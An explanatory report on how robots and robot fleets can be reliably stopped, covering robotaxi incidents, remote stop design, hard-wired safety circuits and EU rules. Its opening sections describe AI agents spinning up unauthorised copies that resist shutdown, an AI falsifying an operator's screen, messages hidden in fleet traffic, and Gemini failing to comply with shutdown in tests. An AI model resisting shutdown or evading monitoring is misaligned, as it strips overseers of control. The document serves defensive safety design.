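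Starting a copy is also easier than keeping it running. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of an earlier METR assessment, agents inside four AI companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against people actively trying to shut them down. The assessment concerned software agents, and its findings may not hold for more capable ones.

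With today's robots, an AI system can keep running after the robot stops mainly because any software it has on a server keeps running. There is no publicly known case of a robot's AI system moving itself to another machine to avoid being halted. A more capable system might manage this if its account let it start programs on other computers. Removing that permission would make it much harder, and a robot seldom needs the permission to do its job.

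### Would anyone notice?

If a robot keeps moving after someone presses its emergency stop, anyone standing beside it will notice at once, although that may be too late to prevent an injury.

Remote supervision leaves longer gaps. If one person oversees 50 robots and looks at each for 10 seconds, each robot goes unwatched for more than eight minutes at a time. That is long enough to download a 6 GB model over a 100 Mbit/s connection, and far longer than it takes to hand over a task. An AI system that controls the main computer could also falsify what the operator's screen shows, for example by listing a program as idle while it is still working.

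Independent measurements can help. A power meter can show that a supposedly idle computer is busy, and a router can log unexpected connections. But a few kilobytes of messages would be hard to spot in a fleet that already uploads gigabytes of video. Allowing connections only to a short list of approved addresses is easier than looking for suspicious messages among millions of normal ones, but it doesn't stop misuse of the fleet server itself.

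Testing before release gives the maker an earlier chance to notice that a model doesn't comply with shutdown. Google DeepMind could see why Gemini hadn't complied because the model wrote out its reasoning. In 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply, the model wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When the model had been warned in advance to allow shutdown, there were fewer failures, but the share rose to 89%. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently at work. A maker should therefore also press the stop button during normal operation, without warning the model, and use instruments the model can't control to check that both the robot and its task have stopped.

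## Should a whole fleet be stoppable from a distance?

An emergency stop button halts only one robot. A bad update, a worm or an AI system that runs in many bodies can affect thousands of robots at once, and only a remote stop could halt most of them within minutes. But whoever controls the remote stop can halt the whole fleet, and a halted machine can be dangerous, as has happened with robotaxis. A fleet of heavy robots should probably have a remote stop anyway, as long as it parks the robots where possible and no single person can use it on the whole fleet.

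### One button at a time

Suppose a faulty update reaches 10,000 humanoids in homes and small businesses, and the maker has to phone each owner to ask them to press the emergency stop. Fifty employees each making one call every five minutes would need almost 17 hours, even if everyone answered. A message from the fleet server could reach most of the robots in seconds.

Robotaxis often have nobody on board to press a stop button. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo made a single decision to suspend freeway rides in every city, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Most of the delay came before that decision,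 as the DMV said similar incidents had occurred in May.

A company may also need to hold a fleet back because a fix sent over the air doesn't work. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May 2026 after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and it sent out new software. Another Waymo later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service when the city flooded on 18 November, but some cars had already stopped in the road. Pausing service keeps cars from taking new passengers, but it doesn't move a car that is already blocking a crossing.

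### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that they can go, and wait for the answer. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests eventually came in faster than staff could answer them.

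Such a queue can grow quickly. In a hypothetical case where staff can answer 20 requests a minute but 30 arrive, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the last one will wait another 15 minutes.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's utilities commission that requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and that it suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, a total of at least 53 hours of standing still. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

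The city's transportation authority counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, which fits Waymo's percentage. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, not cars. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

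The city had no quick way to get the cars off its streets. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on those calls, according to GSMinfo's Russian-language summary of a *Fast Company* investigation. The mayor couldn't get through at first either. Waymo suspended the service after he messaged one of its two chief executives.

To fix this, Waymo sent a fleet-wide command telling its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. The blackout is therefore evidence for both sides, because cars that stood still held up an ambulance and a remote command helped to clear the streets.

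### Wuhan's stalled robotaxis

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports of robotaxis blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). More than 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had stopped. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026).

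Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars. One passenger's 20-minute trip took nearly two hours, and nobody told him why for the first half hour (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

Neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the server than suffered a fault in their driving software. FintecDaily, a Chinese financial news site, cites an industry insider who thinks a safety self-check stopped the cars. Both could be right, since a lost connection may trigger such a check. In that case, the cars blocked the roads because each one followed its own safety rule.

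A stop command from an intruder would have looked much the same to other drivers, so the Wuhan incident is a fair guide to what misuse of a remote stop could do, at least for a hundred cars on one evening. The authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi permits across China until an industry-wide safety review ended in late June. Baidu's service in Wuhan stayed shut for about four months, then reopened in outlying districts.

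### Access to Norway's Chinese buses

A maker may be able to stop its machines remotely even if it never built a stop command. In the summer of 2025, the Norwegian public transport operator Ruter examined a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL in an isolated environment inside a mountain.

Yutong had digital access to its bus's control systems for updates and diagnostics. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* concludes that someone could in theory exploit this access to affect the bus. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses* (2025) reports that the access reached the battery and power management through a Romanian SIM card. VDL's bus couldn't receive over-the-air updates, so it didn't have this vulnerability, but VDL also couldn't repair the bus's software remotely.

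According to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025), the test showed that Yutong could turn the buses off remotely. That claim is stronger than Ruter's own. Ruter found that Yutong had access to the buses, inferred what that access would allow, and stressed that the risk was theoretical, according to the trade site EVMagz. EVMagz puts the number of Yutong buses in Norway at about 850.

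According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong replied that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they cover comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. The second claim is hard to reconcile with access to power management. Even if Yutong does seek approval, this protects a bus only if the bus itself rejects unapproved updates. If the check is only a rule that Yutong's staff follow, an intruder on its server can send updates without approval.

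The bus had only one access point to its critical functions, which makes it easy to isolate from outside connections. Ruter said it would also set stricter security requirements.

Any maker that can update a robot's control software can already stop the robot by sending software that doesn't run. Leaving out the remote stop therefore removes less of the danger than it seems to, because an intruder can still disable the fleet with an update. It also takes away the quickest way for honest staff to park the robots.

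### The robots that a command misses

A stop command works only on robots that receive it. If 99.5% of a fleet of 10,000 is online at any moment, then

robots missed = 10,000 × 0.005 = 50

Even in a fleet of 100, there is a 39% chance that at least one robot is offline when the stop command goes out, if the robots lose their connections independently.

Many of the 50 will be harmless, because they are switched off or will reconnect within a minute and get the command then. But the robots that most need stopping are any that an intruder has deliberately cut off. The server can list the robots that haven't confirmed the command so that staff can phone their owners. However, a hijacked robot can confirm the command and keep moving, so the number that haven't obeyed may be higher than 50.

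The 99.5% is also an average over ordinary days. San Francisco's power cut took down mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 robots are in a city where an emergency disconnects 40% of them. The command then misses 400 robots in that city and only 45 elsewhere.

### Permission that expires

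One way to stop robots that can't receive a command is to let them work only while they have a valid permission. Every minute, the fleet server sends each robot a signed permission that is valid for a fixed time. To stop the fleet, the server stops sending permissions. A robot that has lost its connection also stops when its last permission expires. This is a slow watchdog timer, with a signature that proves who gave the permission.

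The expiring permission works only if the robot's safety controller checks it, because an intruder on the main computer could ignore the expiry. As with TUF's expiring documents, the controller also needs a trustworthy clock. The signing key should be on a different server from the one that sends commands. Otherwise, an AI system or intruder controlling the command server could keep renewing the permission.

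However, a network failure now stops healthy robots too. The table uses an assumed 15 disconnections per robot per year: twelve lasting 5 minutes, two lasting an hour and one lasting 8 hours.

| Permission lasts | Longest time a cut-off robot keeps working | Outages a year that stop a healthy robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 15 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 |
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 |
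| 24 hours | 24 hours | 0 |

None of these settings would protect someone standing next to a faulty robot, because a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 180 metres in two minutes. Expiring permission limits how long a fleet-wide problem can last, but people nearby still need the emergency stop button. Permission that lasts fifteen minutes might suit a heavy robot in a public place, while a robot vacuum could have a day or do without the scheme.

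San Francisco's blackout is a close parallel, because Waymo's cars stood still while they waited for permission that overloaded staff couldn't give. If Zhu is right about the lost connection, Wuhan is an even more direct example of the problem. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, which in effect gives cars there some permission in advance, so they send fewer requests.

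A bigger disaster would put more strain on any such scheme. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants backup remote operations. A local server could be the backup for expiring permission, letting a hospital or factory renew its own robots' permission for a few hours. That would also help if the maker went bankrupt and shut down its servers, which would otherwise stop every robot it had sold.

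### Who should hold the command?

Four parties could reasonably control a remote stop, and they differ in how many robots they can halt and how much they know about the robots' surroundings.

| Holder | Advantage | Main danger | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Usually knows where the robot is and who is near it | Someone steals the owner's login | Works only on the owner's robots |
| Site operator | Knows which aisles and exits must stay clear | An intruder on the site's network halts all work there | Works only on that site; staff check the area before a restart |
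| Maker | Can reach every robot and see a fault that appears in many places | One stolen account or one dishonest employee halts the whole fleet | Several approvals, a limit per command, a public log |
| State | Can act for people who never agreed to have robots around them | An official misuses it, or acts without understanding the machines | Orders go through the maker, for a stated place and time, and are published |

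The maker's stop command is the most useful one against a bad update or a worm, but also the most dangerous, so it needs the strictest controls. Requiring two people to approve every stop would delay it by minutes when robots may be hurting someone. A sensible compromise is to let one employee stop up to 500 robots and require a second to approve stopping more.

Stopping robots in groups also limits misuse. If the server can stop at most 500 robots a minute in a fleet of 10,000, and staff lock out an intruder after four minutes, the intruder will have stopped about 2,000 robots. But a genuine stop would take 20 minutes to reach the whole fleet, which is slow if a worm is spreading. The operator could let two approvers who work in different places lift the limit together.

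In California, public officials can already require companies to send a command to their fleets, though the officials can't send it themselves. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let local emergency officials close an area to driverless vehicles. Companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. They must also respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. SFCTA reports that Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case during San Francisco's blackout. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

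Each order covers a particular area for a period that the official sets and can extend. These limits make an order much safer than a government switch for every robot in the country, which a foreign intruder or a government facing protests might want to use. An order still depends on the company's server and staff, so it may fail in a disaster that disrupts them.

A public log makes a wrongful stop harder to hide, though it can't prevent one. It should record who ordered each stop and why, how many robots received the order, and how long they stood still. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it has for each car. Regulators need such figures to judge whether a remote stop does more good than harm.

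How the robots respond to the command matters as much as who sends it. Zhu says the cars in Wuhan should have pulled over instead of stopping in their lanes, and California's rule requires vehicles to leave an area rather than stop there. Similarly, a warehouse carrier can stop clear of the fire exits, and a humanoid can sit down.

However, parking relies on the robot's own software, which may be faulty or compromised. A car with faulty steering shouldn't drive to the kerb, and a humanoid under an intruder's control won't respond to a command to sit down. The remote stop therefore needs the same backstop as a category 1 emergency stop, with the safety controller cutting power to the motors after a set time. Some humanoids would fall and some cars would block a lane, but that is usually better than letting them keep moving when their software can't be trusted.

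## How can the stop be kept out of the network's reach, and what does the law require?

A safety controller can be a backstop on a hijacked robot only if the hijacker can't reprogram it over the same network. Robot makers can prevent such reprogramming with parts that factories have used for decades. EU law will soon require makers to protect a robot's stop against attack, but none of the main laws or standards requires them to keep it separate from the network.

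### Wiring, keys and switches

The oldest method is to wire the stop so that software can trigger it but can't override it. For example, the motor drives might produce torque only while current flows around a loop in which the button, the safety controller and the main computer each have a contact. If any contact opens, the current stops, and the other two can't restore it. An intruder with root access to the main computer can therefore stop the robot, but can't keep it running after someone presses the button.

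A humanoid has to sit down before its motors lose power, so its emergency stop button can start a delay relay, a switch that cuts the power after a set time. A dial or a fixed component sets that time, so software can't change it.

If the robot also has a programmable safety controller, the maker should sign that controller's firmware with a separate key, held by different people who use a different build server. Someone who stole the ordinary signing key could then change the robot's walking software but not the firmware that controls when it stops.

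A physical switch on the robot protects it even if someone steals the safety key. While the switch is off, it disconnects the line that lets the controller's memory accept a new program, so no message can replace the program, no matter who signed the message. The safety controllers in the Saudi petrochemical plant had a key switch for programming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. A better switch would also disable the motors while it is on, so that people would notice the robot wasn't moving if they left it on. The switch has to break the line itself, because if the controller's software merely reads the switch's position, malicious software already running can ignore the reading.

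The switch protects the stored program but not the copy in the controller's working memory, which is the one the Triton malware changed. An attacker reaches that copy by sending messages that the controller handles badly. A controller that only sends messages isn't exposed to this. A light source on the controller's side and a light sensor on the main computer's side can provide this one-way link. The controller can then report that someone has pressed the button, but the main computer can't send anything back.

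The controller gets no confirmation that a report arrived, so it has to repeat each one. If one report in 100 goes missing at random, the chance of losing three in a row is one in a million. The main computer could still falsify a report before passing it to the fleet server, unless the controller signs it with a key that the main computer doesn't have.

An outward-only link conflicts with the expiring permission described earlier, because something on the robot has to receive each new permission. A maker can solve this by adding a small, separate receiver that checks the permission and controls only one extra contact in the stop loop. An intruder who took over the receiver could disable the remote stop on that robot, but the stop button would still work.

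### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

All this wiring can cut the power, but it can't lower a humanoid to the floor, and the software that normally does so may be the software that has gone wrong. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published a general answer to this kind of problem in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee he chaired, describes his Simplex architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. On a humanoid, the parts might look like this:

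- An advanced controller does the robot's normal work. It can be an AI model that nobody fully understands.
- A baseline controller does much less. It might only stop the robot walking and make it sit, but engineers can check it thoroughly.
- A decision module monitors the robot and switches to the baseline controller when carrying on could lead to harm.

Mehmood et al. (2021) explain that, in the original design, the baseline controller and the decision module are the parts that have to be trustworthy. The maker could send a new advanced controller over the air every week without changing either.

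It is difficult to choose the moment to switch. If the decision module waits until the robot is toppling, the baseline controller can't save it. For a robot standing still, engineers can estimate how close it is to falling forwards from one number:

balance point = x + v × √(h ÷ g)

Here x is how far the centre of mass is in front of the ankles, v is its forward speed, h is its height above the floor and g is 9.81 m/s². If the balance point is beyond the toes, the robot has to take a step or fall. With h at 0.8 m, the square root is about 0.29 seconds. If the toes are 0.1 m in front of the ankles, the centre of mass is 0.02 m in front and the forward speed is 0.2 m/s, the balance point is about 0.08 m in front of the ankles and the robot can recover without a step. At 0.4 m/s, the balance point is at about 0.13 m, so the robot has to step to recover.

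If the advanced controller stops correcting in the first case, the balance point passes the toes after about 0.07 seconds. Hostile software could push it there sooner, so the decision module has to check the robot every few milliseconds. It also needs its own tilt and joint sensors, because an intruder could falsify readings that pass through the main computer.

Engineers have not yet produced a baseline controller that provably brings a humanoid down safely from any position. Mehmood et al. propose a variant, Black-Box Simplex, that doesn't depend on the baseline controller being correct. Before each step, the baseline controller supplies a sequence of commands that should bring the machine to a safe state after the advanced controller's next command. The decision module checks that sequence and, if it passes, allows the advanced controller's command and stores the sequence. Otherwise, the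 machine carries out the last sequence that passed.

This checks further ahead than the safety filters that Bao and colleagues defeated, which checked only the next control step. But the decision module now needs an accurate model of the robot and enough computing power to run it in milliseconds, so the maker has to trust a more complicated module. Simplex designs have kept a balancing pendulum and a small rover under control when their learned software malfunctioned, but a humanoid carrying a box down a ramp is much harder to control.

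### Musk's stop chip

In a TED interview in April 2022, Elon Musk proposed a stop for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, that could not be changed over the network. According to muskwords' *Elon Musk* (2022), an unofficial transcript, he thought it would be important to give the robot a local ROM (read-only memory) chip that "cannot be updated over the air", so that the robot would stop if anyone told it to. Teslarati's *Elon Musk on Optimus humanoid robot production and price* quotes the passage in almost the same words. In his next answer, Musk called for a regulatory agency for AI.

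In 2023 he also promised, in Tesla Oracle's paraphrase (*Tesla shares Optimus robot’s AI progress*), that people would be able to switch Optimus off with a button, a remote control or a phone, and that Tesla would not be able to override them.

Musk was right that a stop should withstand even his own company, but neither statement explains how it would work. A ROM chip protects the program stored in it, but the processor that runs the program also needs its own way to cut the motors' power. Not Tesla App's *Everything we know about Optimus, the Tesla Robot* describes the plan as a ROM with no internet connection that can turn the robot off, which is closer to a complete design. A phone can only send a message, which the robot's software may not act on.

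Recognising a spoken "stop" requires a microphone and far more software than a button does. Factory noise could drown out the word, and sound from a television could trigger a stop by accident. An unnecessary stop does little harm if the robot just sits down, but a missed command could lead to an injury. A voice command is therefore useful as an addition to a button, especially for someone whose hands are trapped.

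There is little public evidence of what Tesla has built, and no public source shows that it has built the stop chip or dropped the idea. Tesla Oracle points out a red button behind the robot's neck in a 2023 video and calls it the power switch. The video can't show whether the button cuts power directly or signals the main computer to do it, and someone facing a moving robot would have to reach around it. In July 2026, code in Tesla's phone app indicated that its robots would respond only to phones on an authorised list, according to Teslarati. This restriction makes sense for ordinary commands, but a visitor without a paired phone also needs a way to stop the robot, as Musk's "anyone" implied. The other features listed in Teslarati's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 shows off a cleaner, factory-ready design* are a consent screen for collecting video in the home and alerts for low battery and mechanical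 faults.

Tesla still has time to include such a stop in Optimus. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that early production has begun, that parts of the design are still changing, and that Musk expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027. Before then, Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy, so anyone who works among them will need a reliable stop long before customers do.

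### Should anyone be able to update the stop?

A stop that nobody can update is immune to stolen keys, bad updates, dishonest employees and AI systems with permission to release software, but its faults can't be fixed. In 2019, for example, a researcher published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of every iPhone from the 4S to the X, and Apple could not repair it on phones it had already sold.

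How much this matters depends on the size of the program. Assume that engineers leave one undiscovered fault per 1,000 lines of code, scattered at random. The chance that a program contains at least one is

chance = 1 − e^(−lines ÷ 1,000)

At one fault per 1,000 lines, a 50-line program that only opens a relay has about a 5% chance of containing at least one fault, and a 500-line one has about a 39% chance. A balancing program of 100,000 lines would have about 100 faults. Most of them wouldn't affect stopping, but a maker couldn't tell in advance which ones would. It is therefore reasonable to make the code that cuts the power permanent, but it would be reckless to do the same with the code that keeps a humanoid upright while it sits down.

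The program that sits the robot down also has to match its body. Lambert reports that the hand is one of the hardest parts of Optimus to get right. If Tesla fitted a heavier hand to robots already in use, their centre of mass would move, and a permanent program tuned for the old hand might tip them over. An Optimus collapsed at a demonstration in late 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*), and whatever the cause, nothing on the robot lowered it gently.

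A sensible middle course is to treat the parts differently:

| Part of the robot | How it changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Button, relay and timer that cut the power | Never, except by replacing the part | Simple enough to test completely |
| Safety controller and sitting program | Rarely, at the robot, with a separate signature | Their faults need repair, but they have little reason to change |
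| Walking, perception and AI models | Over the air, in stages | They change often, and the other parts limit the damage |

To update the safety controller, someone would seat the robot, turn the physical switch and plug in a memory stick. The controller would check the signature and version number, install the new program and display its version. The person would then turn the switch back and press the stop button to check that it still works. Musk's proposal allows this, since he ruled out only remote updates to the chip.

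If each update takes 20 minutes and each robot in a fleet of 10,000 needs one every two years, that is about 1,700 hours of work a year, or roughly one full-time job plus travel. Owners could do some of the updates themselves, but a few never would, and an urgent repair might take weeks to reach the rest. The fixed timer would still cut the power on robots still without the repair, although some might fall. For a heavy robot, closing the remote route to its safety software seems worth these drawbacks.

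### What EU machinery law demands

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive that didn't mention malicious attacks. It binds any company that sells machines in the EU, as well as one that builds robots and uses them in its own factory there. These requirements bear most directly on a networked stop:

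| Subject | What the regulation requires | What it means for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Controls must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where the risks call for it | After UniPwn, a maker can hardly call a Bluetooth takeover unforeseeable |
| Connections | Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard | This covers phone apps, fleet servers and other robots |
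| Records | The machine must show which safety software it runs and keep evidence of changes | A buyer can check the version; authorities can request a five-year log of safety software |
| Learning | Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard | An AI system may not raise its own speed limit |
| Lost network | An interruption must not create a hazard or impede stopping | A stop that works only through the fleet server isn't enough |
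| Emergency stop | It must be available and working at all times, in every mode | An update may not switch it off |

The clause on attacks mentions only third parties, so it doesn't obviously cover the maker's own employees or an AI system. Other clauses cover much of what it leaves out. Faults and logic errors in the controls must not create hazards, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. A robot that learns must also stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

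The regulation is hard to apply to humanoids. It requires machines to be stable enough not to fall, and to be anchored if their shape makes them unstable, but a robot that has to walk can't be anchored. The regulation allows for cases where current technology can't fully achieve an objective, and the maker must then get as close as possible. Its rules on emergency stops suit humanoids better, because the stop must not create additional risks and may trigger "safeguard movements", which could include sitting down. A maker can omit the emergency stop if it wouldn't reduce the risk. A maker might argue this for a humanoid that falls without power, but the argument is weak if the robot could sit down first.

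The law also requires machines that work together to have stop controls that can halt related equipment if its continued operation would be dangerous. If a warehouse fleet counts as machines working together, a worker who stops a robot should also be able to keep the server from sending another in its place. The regulation's chapter on mobile machines requires that, where relevant, a supervisor be able to stop autonomous machines from a distance. In those cases, a maker can't comply by leaving out the network.

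The regulation excludes road vehicles, machines specially designed for the military or police, and household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. The last exclusion probably covers most robot vacuums. The regulation doesn't define "household appliance", so a maker could argue that a home humanoid is one. If the argument succeeded, the emergency stop clauses wouldn't apply to that robot, even though the home is where a robot is most likely to meet children.

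Legally, a change made after sale counts as a "substantial modification" only if the maker didn't foresee or plan it. A planned over-the-air update therefore doesn't count, even if it affects safety, although the maker should have considered it in the original risk assessment. For most machines the maker carries out that assessment itself, but an outside body has to examine systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function.

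### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network, including household robots. According to the European Commission, it will apply in full from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to sell products with secure default settings, fix vulnerabilities without delay, and normally provide security updates for at least five years.

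One part of the Cyber Resilience Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says the duty covers products already on the market and the deadline is 24 hours. The Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 isn't binding.

The reporting duty would have done little about the flaws that researchers found in Shark vacuums and Unitree humanoids, because nobody is known to have used them to attack customers. The duty to repair flaws would have mattered more, but it doesn't start until December 2027.

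The act also makes it harder to justify a safety controller that can never be updated, because makers are expected to be able to fix vulnerabilities through updates. It doesn't require every part to receive updates over the air, so local updates should comply. An Optimus sold in the EU at the very end of 2027 would have to satisfy both the act and the Machinery Regulation.

### Vehicles, industrial standards, and rules outside Europe

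Robotaxis come under different rules. UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to run a certified system for finding, reducing and monitoring cybersecurity risks over a vehicle's life. UN Regulation 156 requires a certified system for managing software updates. After a failed update, the vehicle must return to its previous software or go into a safe state, and it must not install an update while driving if that would be unsafe. Jeep's faulty update installed correctly and failed later, so neither rule would have caught it. The EU has applied both regulations to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States hasn't adopted them. China's similar mandatory standards, GB 44495 and GB 44496, have applied to new models since January 2026.

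ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for factory robots. Its 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. Under IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, the operator divides equipment into zones and controls every connection between them. Its four security levels range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against well-funded specialists. Neither standard is a law, but a customer can make either one binding by contract. The EU also presumes that a machine meets EU legal requirements if it follows a standard that the European Commission has listed for that purpose.

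The United States appears to have no federal safety rule specific to humanoids. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and the national version of ISO 10218 is voluntary. The government can seek a recall of a dangerous consumer product, but usually only after the product is on sale.

China's industry ministry published a policy plan for humanoids in 2023 that calls for stronger safety governance but doesn't prescribe how a stop should work. A 2021 regulation requires makers of network products to report a security flaw to the ministry within two days of learning about it. Unlike the EU's 24-hour duty, this requirement applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw. Critics worry that the Chinese state will learn about flaws before makers have fixed them.

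### Does any rule require a separate stop?

None of these rules requires a robot's emergency stop to be independent of its network. The 1997 edition of IEC 60204-1, the standard behind the stop categories, came very close. Under that edition, an emergency stop that cut power immediately had to use only hard-wired electromechanical parts and could not depend on software or on commands sent over a network. Later editions dropped this requirement once makers could show that safety-rated electronics failed rarely enough.

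That change was reasonable at the time, because electronics can test themselves many times a second, while a worn relay may stick without anyone noticing. But it was justified by failure rates, which don't account for attacks.

IEC 62443 contains the nearest current equivalent. At the standard's highest security level, a system must be able to physically isolate its critical networks from all others. This requirement applies only if the operator chooses that level, and few buyers of a warehouse robot will choose it.

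So makers decide whether the stop has its own circuit, who holds its signing key and whether an update can reach it. A maker could run the stop through the main computer and argue that encryption and logins protect it adequately. After two years of published root access flaws in humanoids, an inspector should be hard to convince. But it would be simpler to bring back a narrower form of the old requirement, under which the final removal of power couldn't depend on anything a remote message can change. Makers could still use electronics for everything before that point.

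### Questions for a maker

The Machinery Regulation requires makers, where applicable, to design machines so that users can test the safety functions. A buyer or inspector can therefore ask for a demonstration of these functions as well as an explanation.

- Does the button still cut the power if the main computer has crashed or is running hostile software? A maker with a hard-wired stop can show this by disconnecting the computer and pressing the button.
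- How long can software delay the loss of power, and what sets that time? The answer should be a timer that software can't change.
- Who can sign new software for the safety controller? It should be different people from those who sign ordinary updates, with a different key.
- What does somebody have to do at the robot before its safety software can change? If there is a physical switch, ask what happens when someone leaves it on.
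- Which messages can the safety controller receive? With an outward-only link there are none, and a maker who supports a remote stop should be able to describe the one exception.
- What takes over if the AI fails while the robot is carrying something? Under a Simplex design the maker can name the baseline controller and show the positions from which it has brought the robot down safely.
- Can a visitor with no phone, password or account stop the robot?
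- If the stop itself turns out to have a fault, how will the repair reach this robot, and how long will it take? "Over the air" is a worrying answer, and so is "it can't".
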